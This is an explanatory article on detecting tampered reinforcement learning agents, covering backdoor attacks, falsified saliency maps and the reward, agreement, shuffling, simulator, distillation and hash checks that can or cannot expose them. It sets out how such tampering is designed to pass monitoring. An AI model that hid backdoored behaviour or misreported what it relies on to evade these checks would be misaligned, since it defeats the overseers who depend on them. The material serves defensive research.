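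Engineers often watch an agent's maps over whole episodes, so an attack that only partly succeeds is easier to notice than with single images. If top-k fooling worked on an agent's frames as often as it did for LRP on ResNet50, it would fail on about 385 of every 1,000 frames. A viewer might see the original highlights appear and disappear, and an average over the episode would still show them faintly.

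A trigger avoids this problem by leaving most frames untouched. None of the agent backdoors described earlier adds a false explanation, so combining the two in an agent is only plausible. In Pong, a full disguise could make the trigger's effect look like an ordinary misjudgement, because the map would still highlight the ball when the paddle moved down instead of up. Comparing average maps would not help much either. If the trigger appeared in 10 of 1,000 frames and completely replaced the map in each, the average distance between the clean and tampered agents' maps would rise by only 0.01.

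## Why reward monitoring and other behaviour checks can miss the tampering

The engineer who downloaded the Pong agent will probably check its score first. Huai and colleagues expect users to do this, and warn that a user who runs a badly poisoned agent on validation games will reject it. But a score check will miss tampering that doesn't lower the score, and can miss tampering that lowers it slightly unless the engineer runs enough games to detect the drop.

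### How many games a reward comparison takes

Suppose the engineer has a clean agent as well as the suspect one and compares their average returns. Let σ be the standard deviation of the return between episodes, and δ the smallest drop worth detecting. Each agent then has to play about

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

episodes. Setting z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ = 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size δ. The factor of 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. With σ = 100 points and δ = 10 points,

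n = 2 × 100² × (1.96 + 0.842)² / 10² ≈ 1,570.

Detecting a 5-point drop takes four times as many episodes as detecting a 10-point drop. An engineer who runs only 30 episodes per agent has an 80% chance of noticing a 72-point drop, so finding no significant difference after 30 episodes does not rule out a substantial loss. Pong is easier to test because strong agents score almost the same in every game. With a standard deviation of 1 point, about 63 games per agent are enough to detect a half-point drop.

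Without a clean agent, the engineer could compare the suspect agent's average score with the score in the documentation. If the documented score were exact, half as many episodes would be enough. But the supplier wrote the documentation, and a dishonest supplier can report the tampered agent's average.

The engineer could also train a reference agent, but clean agents from separate training runs differ in skill. Suppose their true averages have a standard deviation of 20 points. Two clean agents would then typically differ by about 28 points, and about 31% of clean agents would fall at least 10 points below the overall average. A 10-point gap would therefore not be evidence of tampering, however many episodes the engineer runs.

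### When no number of games is enough

If the tampered agent chooses actions with the same probabilities as the clean agent in every state it visits, its games follow the same distribution. The average game score, the spread of scores, the length of the rallies and the frequency of disastrous games are then all the same. Adding the same term to the agent's score for each action leaves these probabilities unchanged, so no statistic calculated from the games can reveal it.

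A small, steep ripple in the scores may cause a tiny loss, which a long enough test would in principle detect. If the loss were 0.01 points and σ were 10, the test would take about 16 million episodes per agent. An engineer has to examine something other than the score to find either kind of tampering.

### Training records

Someone who trains an agent, or monitors its training, can compare its learning curve (return plotted against training time) with those of earlier clean runs. An unusually slow or uneven curve might mean that something has interfered with learning. This check is of little use for a downloaded agent, because MPDRLI starts from a trained agent and the supplier can publish the clean agent's learning curve alongside the tampered weights.

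Defenders can also monitor the rewards in the training data. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier backdoor attacks relied on rewards far outside the environment's natural range and failed once the training process enforced that range. Their own attack stays within the range. It inserts the trigger into past observations and replaces actions that earned high returns with the attacker's chosen action. In several environments the backdoor worked every time, with little effect on ordinary performance. A range check would also miss MPDRLI, because that attack changes the training loss, not the recorded rewards.

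Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Angel or Demon*, suggest monitoring the sharpness of the training loss, which measures how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. In their experiments, backdoor attacks made the range of sharpness values during training more than seven times as wide. However, an alarm threshold is hard to set because the values ran from about −1.7 to 2.7 in one task and from about −26,000 to 36,000 in another. A training technique designed to reduce sharpness also removed nearly all the excess that the backdoors caused, without removing the backdoors.

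Ma and colleagues did not test attacks on explanations. An attack could change a gradient map without an obvious change in sharpness, because the map describes how the outputs respond to the input, while sharpness describes how the loss responds to the weights.

### Agreement with a reference agent

An agreement test gives the suspect agent and a reference agent the same states and counts how often they choose the same action. If the reference is the clean original, this is far more sensitive than comparing the agents' scores. A deep Q-network that always takes the action with the highest Q-value should agree with an exact copy of itself every time, so a single disagreement shows that the weights differ.

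If the original and tampered agents disagree in a share q of states, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent states is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1%, testing 299 states gives a 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement. A real test would need more frames, because consecutive frames are similar rather than independent. An engineer who has the original agent can also compare the two sets of weights directly.

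The reference will usually be an agent from a separate training run. Clean agents from separate runs also disagree with each other, especially where several actions are about equally good. An agreement rate of 80% is therefore suspicious only if clean agents normally agree with the reference more often than that.

With either kind of reference, the test will almost always miss a low ripple, and it always misses a shared term because a shared term never changes the chosen action. If the reference were the original, comparing the scores themselves would reveal a shared term. This doesn't work for the logits of separately trained actors, because the logits of clean agents can also differ by a shared term.

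### Predicted and realised returns

A deep Q-network's scores predict discounted returns, so an engineer can check them after a game by subtracting each Q(s, a) from the discounted return that followed the action. The same test works for a critic's V(s), but not for an actor's logits, which do not predict returns.

This test can expose a shifted Q-function even when the agent plays normally. Suppose a clean network predicts returns accurately, and an attacker adds 10x₂ to every Q-value, where x₂ is the height of the opponent's paddle relative to the agent's. The predictions are 5 too high when x₂ = 0.5 and 5 too low when x₂ = −0.5. These errors may cancel in an average over the whole game, but they form a sloping line when the engineer plots them against x₂.

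Comparing predictions with realised returns can also reveal shifts that barely change the training loss. If the added term stays at 5 from one frame to the next, it raises the prediction by 5 and the training target by 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so the Bellman error changes by only 0.05. The comparison shows the full error of 5.

But the test can't find a small, steep ripple. The term 0.0004 sin(250,000x₂) from the earlier example changes a prediction by at most 0.0004. If realised returns have a standard deviation of 1 around their expected value, detecting a shift of that size with the same error rates as before would take about 49 million independent states, all near a peak of the ripple, because peaks and troughs cancel out. The test also misses a term such as 10(x₂ − x₁) if the opponent's paddle position matches the ball's in every test state.

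Inaccurate value estimates do not prove tampering, since deep Q-networks tend to overestimate returns even without an attacker. Attackers can also design for a check on these estimates, so passing it does not rule tampering out. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes SpecDRL, a backdoor attack that adjusts the poisoned rewards to keep the agent's value estimates consistent within a set tolerance. Across 12 Atari games, the backdoor worked nearly every time and the agents kept their ordinary performance. The Bellman term in MPDRLI's objective also favours accurate predictions.

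### Scanning for a trigger

A backdoor scanner searches for a trigger, which is a small change that can be added to many different inputs to make the agent switch to a particular action or play badly. It compares the agent's behaviour with and without each candidate trigger. MPDRLI uses no trigger and plants no hidden action, so even a perfect scanner would find no backdoor. A scanner that examines only actions would also miss a trigger that changes only the explanation, like the one Noppel and colleagues built for classifiers.

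Scanners can miss ordinary backdoors too, because there are so many possible triggers. Trying every black-and-white patch of 3 × 3 pixels in every position of an 84 × 84 frame would require about 3.4 million tests, and triggers don't have to be patches. In the reward-poisoning attack that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, the trigger for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is a head angle between 3 and 4 degrees. SpecDRL hides its triggers in the parts of the input to which the agent is least sensitive. Some defences use saliency maps to narrow the search, but an attacker may have altered those maps.

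### When changed reliance lowers the reward

Another common check compares the agent's return on levels it saw in training with its return on held-out levels. In Pong, a new opponent serves the same purpose as held-out levels. This check can reveal a change in which features the agent relies on if the new levels separate features that were correlated in training.

Suppose a tampered Pong agent follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and has to return 100 balls in each game. For most balls, both features indicate the same move. When they indicate opposite moves, the tampered agent in the two-feature example moves the right way with probability 0.12, and the clean agent with probability 0.88. Assume that each extra wrong move loses one point and that the score per game has a standard deviation of 3 points.

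| Share of balls for which the features disagree | Expected loss per game | Games per agent to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | No number is enough |
| 1% | 0.76 points | 245 |
| 5% | 3.8 points | 10 |
| 10% | 7.6 points | 3 |

The loss grows in proportion to how often the features disagree, and the number of games needed to detect it is inversely proportional to the square of the loss. An engineer can therefore learn more from three games against an erratic opponent than from a hundred against the usual one. In a real game, the numbers would depend on how late in the rally the features diverge and whether the agent has time to recover.

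New levels don't automatically separate the right features. A faster ball or a different background would not help if the opponent still tracked the ball perfectly. The engineer has to guess which features the agent might have confused, and the attacker may have changed the saliency map that could suggest them.

A failure on new levels does not prove tampering, since some of the untampered Pong and taxi agents described earlier also failed under new conditions. Testing on new levels can still show the engineer a real weakness in the agent. But it cannot detect tampering that only makes the explanation misreport what the agent relies on, because the agent still plays normally on those levels.

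### Normal scores from backdoored agents

Backdoor attacks change an agent's behaviour, not its explanations, but they show that an agent can earn a normal return despite a serious hidden fault.

Zhang and colleagues trained backdoored agents for Hopper and for Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. Without the trigger, the Hopper agent's average return was 3,410, or 2.18% below the clean agent's, and the Walker2D agent's was 4.59% below. With the trigger, the Hopper agent's return fell by 82.31% and the Walker2D agent's by 71.27%. The trigger did little harm to the clean Hopper agent, which scored 3,486 without it and 3,449 with it.

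These figures come from favourable settings of a parameter that controls how strongly the attack pushes the agent towards the backdoor. At other settings, return without the trigger fell by as much as 23% in Hopper and 26% in Walker2D. If an agent's return varied by 10% of its average between episodes, detecting a drop of 2.18% would take about 330 episodes per agent, while detecting a drop of 23% would take only three. But an attacker can try several settings and release only the agent with the smallest drop.

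Ma and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 14,664 cases, with four attack methods and nine control tasks. They mainly studied how backdoors interact with techniques that help a network keep learning, but the table gives their results without these techniques. Ordinary performance is measured without the trigger, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the target for the task. Clean agents averaged 0.989.

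| Tasks | When the attacker added the backdoor | Ordinary performance | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | During training | 0.971 | About 70% |
| Classic control | After training | 1.000 | About 70% |
| Physics control | During training | 0.965 | About 60% |
| Physics control | After training | 1.000 | About 20% |
| Robots | During training | 0.867 | About 60% |
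| Robots | After training | 0.745 | About 20% |

In the classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, backdoored agents reached the target score even though the trigger usually worked. The scale stops at 1, so an agent that had been above the target could get worse and still score 1.000. In Lunar Lander, one of the physics tasks, a backdoored agent scored 244 without the trigger but −883 with it, far below a random policy's −175.

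A reward check would often have caught the tampering in robot-control agents. Hopper agents that received a backdoor after training averaged between 0.023 and 0.538 in ordinary performance, depending on the attack method. The lowest score is barely better than random. A poor return is therefore a good reason to reject an agent, though a normal return is only weak evidence that nobody has tampered with it. MPDRLI also alters an agent after training, but Huai and colleagues tested it only on Atari games, so it might not preserve the return as well in robot control.

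In theory, the SleeperNets attack can plant a backdoor without reducing the agent's ordinary return at all. It rewards the agent for taking the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is present, then adjusts the previous reward so that reaching a state with the trigger is worth exactly as much as reaching the same state without it. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, with these altered rewards, a policy is optimal in ordinary states exactly when it is optimal for the original task. The proof requires that the trigger never occurs in ordinary play, and the guarantee applies only if training finds an optimal policy.

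Simpler attacks that always add the same bonus to the reward have no such guarantee. In an example from the same paper, the bonus makes a slow route to the finish give more total reward than a fast one, so the agent learns to take the slow route and its ordinary return falls.

### The theorems in the 2020 paper

The theorems of Huai and colleagues cover UADRLI ("universal adversarial attack against DRL interpretations"), the companion attack that alters frames during play, but not MPDRLI, whose effect on the return is known only from experiments.

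UADRLI adds one fixed pattern to a small region of the frame, with a limit ε on the size of the change. The attacker designs the pattern so that the agent takes a wrong action and the saliency map does not highlight the altered region. Adding the pattern to every frame would ruin the score, so the attacker adds it only in states where the Q-scores of the available actions have low variance. In those states, a wrong action usually lowers the score only slightly.

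Huai and colleagues tested this on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders with ε = 0.12. Attacking the 10% of steps with the lowest variance left the reward close to normal, while attacking the 10% with the highest variance caused the largest loss. In a Pong example, the agent moved up instead of down, and the map did not mark the altered corner. An engineer who had both the original and the altered frames could detect the attack by comparing the agent's actions on each, since UADRLI is designed to change those actions.

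The first theorem assumes that rewards are at most R in size and that the perturbation changes the probabilities of the next state by at most Lε in total. If the rewards themselves stay the same, the best achievable return changes by at most

γRLε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 0.12, the bound is 1,188L. Returns can differ by at most 200 in this case, so the bound is informative only if L is below about 0.17. Huai and colleagues do not estimate L for any game.

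The second theorem concerns an agent that keeps following its original policy for T steps. It guarantees that the return changes by at most ω if

ε ≤ (1/K) · (ω / (12 |S| T G))²,

where K is a constant like L that also covers changes in reward, |S| is the number of possible states and G is the highest return achievable in T steps. Even for a small task with K = 1, 1,000 states, T = 100, G = 10 and ω = 1, ε would have to be below 0.00000000000001. The experiments used 0.12, and Atari games have far more than 1,000 states.

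The proofs also rely on the questionable assumption that the game responds as if the altered frame were real. In UADRLI, the game continues from the real frame, and the damage comes from the agent's wrong action.

### Another meaning of "reward-preserving"

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses the phrase for attacks that help train agents to withstand disturbances. These attacks do not have to leave the return almost unchanged. For each state and action, an attack is α-reward-preserving if

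Q(attack) ≥ Q(worst) + α · (Q(normal) − Q(worst)).

Here Q(normal) is the best return achievable without an attack, Q(worst) is the best achievable under the most damaging attack allowed, and Q(attack) is the best achievable under the attack in question. If Q(normal) is 100, Q(worst) is 20 and α is 0.3, Q(attack) must be at least 44. An attack could therefore lower the best achievable return by 56 points and still count as reward-preserving. An agent that has not adapted to the attack might lose even more.

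The limit keeps the task solvable during training. The paper gives the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. A disturbance that is harmless on open ground can make the bridge impossible to cross, and if there is no other route, the agent can't learn to reach its goal. In a small grid world, an agent that planned for the worst attack avoided the path to the goal. With α = 0.3, the agent reached the goal while still allowing for disturbances.

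## Checks on the explanations and what each can catch

An engineer who finds nothing wrong with an agent's play can still examine its explanations. Some checks need only the downloaded weights, and others need a simulator or new training runs. The most revealing checks change the agent's input and compare how it responds with what a saliency map marks.

### Looking at the maps

Most people start by watching the maps during play and forming a hypothesis about what the agent is doing. Atrey and colleagues tested three such hypotheses on agents for Breakout and for Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers change the game's state. The game drew a new frame after each change, so the agent saw a normal screen instead of a partly blurred one.

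Several observers had noticed saliency on gaps in the Breakout bricks and concluded that agents learn to aim the ball through these tunnels. If so, a tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the whole brick pattern sideways. The tunnel's saliency depended heavily on its location, weakening when the tunnel moved left and strengthening when it moved right.

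In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the agent's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to find its place in a memorized route. The researchers altered the display in four ways, such as fixing it at one value or resetting it to zero every few steps, and averaged the results over 50 runs of 1,000 steps. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency on the display stayed close to normal. Across three explainers, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between −0.10 and 0.29, so the maps gave little indication of which alterations would hurt the agent.

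The third claim was that Amidar agents attend more to nearby enemies than to distant ones. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its object saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.04.

The study covers two games and one learning algorithm, so it can't show how often such stories fail in general. Its lasting contribution is a template for making them testable: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. Beylier and colleagues later compared maps with behaviour tests and found better agreement between the two. They trained some agents in a version of Pong where a second ball was worthless, and others in a version where hitting it back earned reward. They then gave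 20 agents of each kind 100 trials in which the paddle could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly went for the ball that their maps marked more strongly, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference.

Looking at an agent's map therefore isn't enough to tell whether someone has tampered with the agent. A clean Pong agent can have a map that leaves out the ball, and a tampered agent that follows the opponent can have a map that marks it. An odd map is a reason to run further checks, which are still worth running when the map looks sensible.

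### Randomizing the weights

An explainer can produce convincing maps that depend little on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps each time. This destroys what the network has learned, so a useful explainer should give a very different map.

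Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers were randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. A bird's outline remained visible in the map after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation with the original signed map fell to about zero almost immediately.

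Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps from networks trained on shuffled labels with maps from networks trained on the correct ones. Gradients passed this test too. A reinforcement learning agent has no labels to shuffle, so only the weight test applies directly. That test needs no training and takes little more time than computing the maps.

The weight test checks whether the explainer depends on the agent's weights, but it can't show whether the agent has been tampered with. A linear agent's gradient map is a list of its weights, so randomizing them changes the map whether or not an attacker chose the original values. The test is still worth running first, because an explainer that ignores the weights can't reveal an attack on them. If the company's engineer used guided backpropagation, for example, the maps might show neat outlines of the ball and paddles for both the clean and tampered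 agents.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that test results depend on the data, so a failed test is not always conclusive. When images were built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed, as did plain gradients.

### Comparing explainers

The engineer can also compute several kinds of map for the same frame. But different explainers often disagree even about clean models. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no feature-attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

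The pattern of disagreement between the gradient map and the blur map is more informative than its size. Suppose an attacker adds a low, steep ripple to the two-feature Pong agent, whose inputs are the ball (x₁) and the opponent's paddle (x₂). The gradient map then marks the paddle as 50 times as important as the ball. But blurring the paddle (resetting x₂ from 0.5 to 0) changes the "up" score by at most 0.0004, which gives the paddle a saliency of at most 0.00000008, compared with 1 for the ball. An engineer should investigate any feature that is important in the gradient map but negligible in the blur map, because it has a steep slope but little effect.

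Two explanation methods can also agree and both be wrong about what decides the action. If the attacker adds 10x₂ to both action scores, the gradient map of the "up" score and the blur map of the raw scores both mark the opponent's paddle, even though the added term doesn't change which action scores higher.

### Explaining the choice instead of a score

The engineer can avoid the problem of such a shared term by explaining the agent's choice between actions. For an actor, the explainer can use the action probabilities, but when the agent is nearly certain, these barely respond to changes in the input and their gradients shrink towards zero. The difference between two actions' scores avoids this problem. It also works for a deep Q-network, which has no probabilities, and requires almost no extra computation. In games with more than two actions, the engineer can subtract the runner-up's score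 from the chosen action's.

Two tampered agents described earlier have the same map, with an "up" gradient of (−8, 10), but the ball-following agent still tracks the ball and the switched agent doesn't. Subtracting "down" from "up" gives 4x₁ for the ball-following agent, the same as for the clean agent, and −16x₁ + 20x₂ for the switched agent. The gradients of these differences are (4, 0) and (−16, 20), so the engineer can tell the two agents apart.

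Any term that the attacker adds equally to all the scores disappears from this map, but a ripple in only one score remains, so this check works best alongside one that uses larger changes to the input.

### Smoothing gradients

SmoothGrad should suppress ripples because it averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. In the two-feature example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 spans several waves of the ripple, so the upward and downward slopes cancel on average. But the ripple's slope varies between −100 and 100, so averaging over 50 copies still leaves a random error of about 10, five times the ball's slope of 2. Reducing the error to a tenth of the ball's slope would take about 125,000 copies.

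*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) proposes a cheaper method for classifiers, called β-smoothing. To compute the map, the method replaces each ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a rounded version:

softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βx))

A lower β gives a rounder corner. In the paper's experiments, lowering β recovered the original maps, and β-smoothing resisted manipulation about as well as SmoothGrad with much less computation. But the attacks in those experiments altered the input image, not the weights, so the results may not extend to a tampered network. A very low β also changes the network's outputs, so the map describes a somewhat different network from the one that chooses the agent's actions.

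Neither method removes a shared term such as 10x₂, because its slope is 10 everywhere and averaging leaves it unchanged.

### Projecting gradients onto realistic inputs

Training leaves unconstrained the part of the gradient that points away from realistic inputs. Anders and colleagues propose a defence that discards this part by projecting the gradient onto the directions in which realistic inputs can vary.

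In the two-feature game, the only such direction is the one in which x₁ and x₂ rise or fall together. The projection replaces both slopes with their average, so the clean agent's slopes of (2, 0) and both tampered agents' slopes of (−8, 10) all become (1, 1).

The projection undoes the attack on the map but also removes the information the engineer wanted. Both features now look equally important for every agent, including the switched one. The projection can't separate features that always vary together, because the data contain no direction in which they differ.

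The method also requires estimating the realistic directions. Anders and colleagues say this takes a lot of resources and is challenging for large datasets such as ImageNet. It should be easier in Pong, where a simulator could move the ball or a paddle one pixel at a time and record how the frame changes.

### Removing or shuffling features

A more direct approach is to alter a feature and count how often the agent's action changes. Cheng and colleagues describe such tests as the common way to measure an explanation's fidelity. Researchers remove the features that an explanation marks as critical, which should hurt performance substantially, and separately remove those it marks as unimportant, which should have little effect. For a Pong agent, the engineer could cover the 706 highest-scored pixels in each frame and compare the effect with covering 706 random ones. If covering the random pixels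 has the larger effect, the map is wrong about what the agent relies on.

Covering pixels creates off-distribution inputs. Shuffling distorts the input less because it replaces a feature's value with its value from another recorded state, so each value is realistic, though the combination may not be.

In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied both removal and shuffling to an agent that recommends sepsis treatment. The simulation was built from about 17,000 patient records, and the agent saw 47 clinical features. The agent achieved the highest survival probability possible in the simulation, but the tests indicated that it relied mainly on the patient's previous doses instead of the patient's changing condition, a strategy that could fail outside the training data. Nobody had tampered with this agent, and Gross notes that standard evaluation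 would not have revealed the weakness.

The table shows the results of shuffling and the gradient checks on the two-feature agents. The gradients are measured at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, and those for the ripple are the largest possible near that point. For shuffling, the features are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the agent takes the action with the higher score.

| Agent | Gradient of "up" score | Gradient of "up" minus "down" | Projected gradient of "up" score | Actions changed by shuffling x₁ | Actions changed by shuffling x₂ |
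|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (1, 1) | 50% | 0% |
| Shared term 10x₂ added | (2, 10) | (4, 0) | (6, 6) | 50% | 0% |
| Ripple added | (2, 100) | (4, 100) | (51, 51) | About 50% | About 0% |
| Ball-following, tampered | (−8, 10) | (4, 0) | (1, 1) | 50% | 0% |
| Switched, tampered | (−8, 10) | (−16, 20) | (1, 1) | 20% | 70% |

Shuffling is the only check in the table that is unaffected by any of the cosmetic changes and still identifies the switched agent. It works because it measures actions. Measuring the change in raw scores instead would be misleading because of the shared term.

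Shuffling can miss important features when they are redundant. Suppose an agent moves up whenever x₁ + x₂ is positive, and both features are currently positive. If the engineer set either one to zero, the agent would still move up, so both would look unimportant even though together they determine the action. Removing features in pairs or groups would reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

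### Changing one object in the simulator

With a simulator, the engineer can change one object in the game itself and leave everything else the same. This is the clearest way to tell whether the agent has changed what it relies on or the explanation is wrong about what it relies on.

Suppose the ball and the opponent's paddle are both above the agent's paddle, at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5. All the agents move up. The engineer then moves only the opponent's paddle, to x₂ = −0.5. The ball-following agent scores "up" at −9 and "down" at −11, so it still moves up. Its map marks the opponent's paddle, but the paddle doesn't affect its choice. The switched agent scores "up" at −9 and "down" at 9, so it now moves down, which shows that its map correctly marked that paddle. If the engineer instead moves only the ball, to x₁ = −0.5, the ball-following agent correctly moves down and the switched agent wrongly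 keeps moving up.

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) automates such experiments for environments with named variables, such as a taxi's position and its passenger's location. Starting from one state, the program changes one variable by one step at a time and records the agent's action in each new state. It collects the connected region of states in which the action stays the same, then finds the smallest change that leads to a different action. The program doesn't use weights, scores or gradients, so changes that affect only those can't alter its results.

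In the taxi game, a well-trained agent's decision to drive south held across 125 states. Its decision to pick up a passenger held in only three, as it should, because that action works in just one place. In the same driving state, a half-trained agent chose the wrong direction, and any single step changed its choice. The same measurement would expose the switched Pong agent. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the clean agent changes its action only after the ball moves by 0.5, while the switched agent changes its action after the opponent's paddle moves by 0.1.

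The search becomes slow when the region is large. Elashkin and Grumberg note that raw pixels make poor variables, so the engineer needs to decide which objects matter before starting. Some states in the search may also never occur in play, and the agent's responses to them could be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary games.

Atrey and colleagues warn of "fat-hand" interventions, in which changing one object unintentionally alters something else that matters. A Pong agent typically sees several recent frames at once, so moving the ball in only the latest one also changes its apparent speed. To avoid this, the engineer should redraw all the frames. Agents with a memory are harder to test, because they may remember what they saw before the change.

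### Training comparison agents

The engineer can train reference agents with the same recipe and check whether the suspect agent's maps fall outside their range. Clean agents vary, so one reference is not enough. If the suspect agent is clean and differs from n references only by chance, it has a 1/(n + 1) probability of being the most unusual of the group. Limiting false alarms to 5% therefore requires training 19 references, which is far more training than most teams hoped to avoid by downloading an agent.

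The comparison works better with the saliency on each object than with top-k overlap, which background noise can dominate. It also requires knowing the training recipe, since different algorithms produce very different maps even when their agents score the same. A supplier who misstates the recipe can make a clean agent look tampered with, or the reverse.

A less demanding option is distillation, in which the engineer trains a new network to copy the suspect agent's actions. A shared term never affects those actions, so the copy would not learn it, and a low ripple would leave almost no trace in the copy. The copy must start from new random weights, because starting from the suspect agent's weights could preserve the tampering. Xing and colleagues distilled agents this way to obtain clearer maps, but no published study appears to have tested whether distillation removes the effects of MPDRLI.

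Distillation does not reveal what the original agent relied on. Suppose the engineer trains a linear copy, starting from weights of zero, on games in which x₂ always equals x₁. Every training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the copy ends up using the two features equally, whichever agent it learned from. Its map correctly describes the copy, which the engineer should then deploy. Distillation can preserve or detect the original agent's reliance only if the training data include states in which the features differ.

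### Checking where the weights came from

None of these tests is necessary if the engineer can confirm that the downloaded weights are the ones the original developer released. The developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and the engineer can compare it with the hash of the downloaded file. Changing a single weight changes the hash. The check takes seconds and would expose an attacker who edits a sound agent and uploads it under a similar name.

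The published hash must come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because anyone who can replace the file on a web page can usually replace the hash beside it. A match proves only that the file is the published one, so it offers no protection if the developer is dishonest or if someone compromised the original training.

Retraining from scratch removes any alteration to the old weights, but it takes a lot of compute and doesn't help if the tampering comes from a library or simulator that the new run also uses. Continuing to train the suspect agent is less reliable, because a term such as 10(x₂ − x₁) is zero in ordinary play and the training loss doesn't remove it.

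A full training record allows a stronger check. If the developer saved the weights at regular intervals, the engineer can compute maps for each saved version on the same set of frames. Beylier and colleagues used a fixed set so that any change in the maps would have to come from the weights. An abrupt late change while the return stayed level would be a better reason to investigate than a large gradual one, since their DQN and QR-DQN agents for Breakout gradually moved much of their saliency back to the bricks after the quick changes of early training. The engineer can also rerun the training between two saved versions and compare the result with the later one. The two should be close over a short interval, though they may not match exactly because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order.

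### SHINE and the cost of corrupted explanations

Some defences use explanations to find other kinds of tampering, so an attack on explanations could weaken those defences too. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), for example, presents a method that locates a backdoor's trigger and then trains the agent to ignore it.

SHINE starts from games the agent has played in an environment where the trigger may appear. It fits a model that predicts each game's result from its steps, then uses the model to pick out the steps that contributed most to defeats. Next, it searches for a mask that hides as many input features as possible without changing the agent's actions at those steps. Since the trigger caused the bad actions, the features left visible probably contain it. SHINE averages their values to reconstruct the trigger.

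The second stage retrains the agent to earn more reward in the environment with the trigger. To protect the agent's ordinary play, a constraint limits how much its action probabilities can change, on average, in states that SHINE classifies as trigger-free.

Yuan and colleagues tested SHINE on three Atari games, a cooperative combat game and three simulated contests between robots or humanoid figures. In Pong, with the trigger appearing at random, the backdoored agent scored an average of −0.010 before SHINE retrained it and 0.728 afterward. A clean agent scored 0.816 in the same environment. Retraining without locating the trigger raised the score to only 0.032, and it lowered the agent's score when the trigger was absent from 0.680 to 0.286. SHINE needed as few as 20 lost games, but it can act only after the trigger has harmed the agent's performance.

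SHINE would be of little use against MPDRLI itself, because there is no trigger to find. The greater concern is an agent with both a backdoor and corrupted explanations. If the mask selected the wrong part of the screen, SHINE would reconstruct the wrong trigger. It would then class states containing the real trigger as clean, and the constraint would help preserve the harmful action in those states.

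This is an inference that nobody appears to have tested. Yuan and colleagues found only one existing attack on explanations of agents, by Huai and colleagues. They note that it targets gradient maps and would not apply directly to SHINE, which explains agents by a different mechanism. They expect a suitable attack to take considerable effort and leave it to future work. Their results suggest that retraining with a badly reconstructed trigger can make an agent perform worse. An older method designed for classifiers matched the real Pong trigger poorly, with an accuracy score of 0.268 out of 1 compared with SHINE's 0.998. After the same retraining with that trigger, the agent averaged −0.102, worse than before. Accuracy was not the only factor, though, since another method scored 0.936 and its agent still reached only 0.124.

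Later defences may depend less on explaining whole episodes. *PolicyGuard* (2026) evaluates individual steps while the agent is running, and its experiments include a comparison with SHINE, which is given complete episodes.

### Which checks to use

An attacker who knows which check the engineer will run may design the tampering to pass it.

| Check | What it can reveal | Cost | Main blind spot |
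|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the maps | Obvious oddities worth testing | Very low | Clean maps can look odd and false ones sensible |
| Randomizing the weights | Explainers that ignore the network | Low | Reveals nothing about the agent's honesty |
| Comparing explainers | Steep slopes with little effect | Low to moderate | Explainers also disagree about clean agents |
| Explaining score differences | Terms added to every action's score | Very low | Ripples in a single score |
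| Smoothing gradients | Ripples | Low for β-smoothing, high for SmoothGrad | Shared terms |
| Projecting gradients | Slopes that matter only for unrealistic inputs | High for complex images | Can't separate features that vary together |
| Removing or shuffling features | Features that affect actions | Low to moderate | Features that back each other up; unrealistic inputs |
| Changing one object | Whether reliance has changed or the map is wrong | Moderate; needs a simulator | Objects nobody thought to change |
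| Training reference agents | Maps outside the normal range | Very high | Unknown or false training recipe |
| Distillation | Little by itself, but may remove false slopes | Moderate to high | The copy may rely on other features |
| Comparing fingerprints | Files that differ from the published ones | Very low | Dishonest developer or compromised training |
| Rerunning saved training | Weights that don't follow from the record | High | Compromised software used in both runs |

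An engineer who has only the weights and some sample frames should first compare the file's fingerprint, then confirm that the chosen explainer passes the weight test. Next, the engineer should compute maps from score differences, in signed and absolute form, and compare them with blur maps. Editing the frames can roughly test the agent's actions. Atrey and colleagues note that someone without a configurable simulator could reproduce their shifted bricks by editing pixels, though it would be more tedious.

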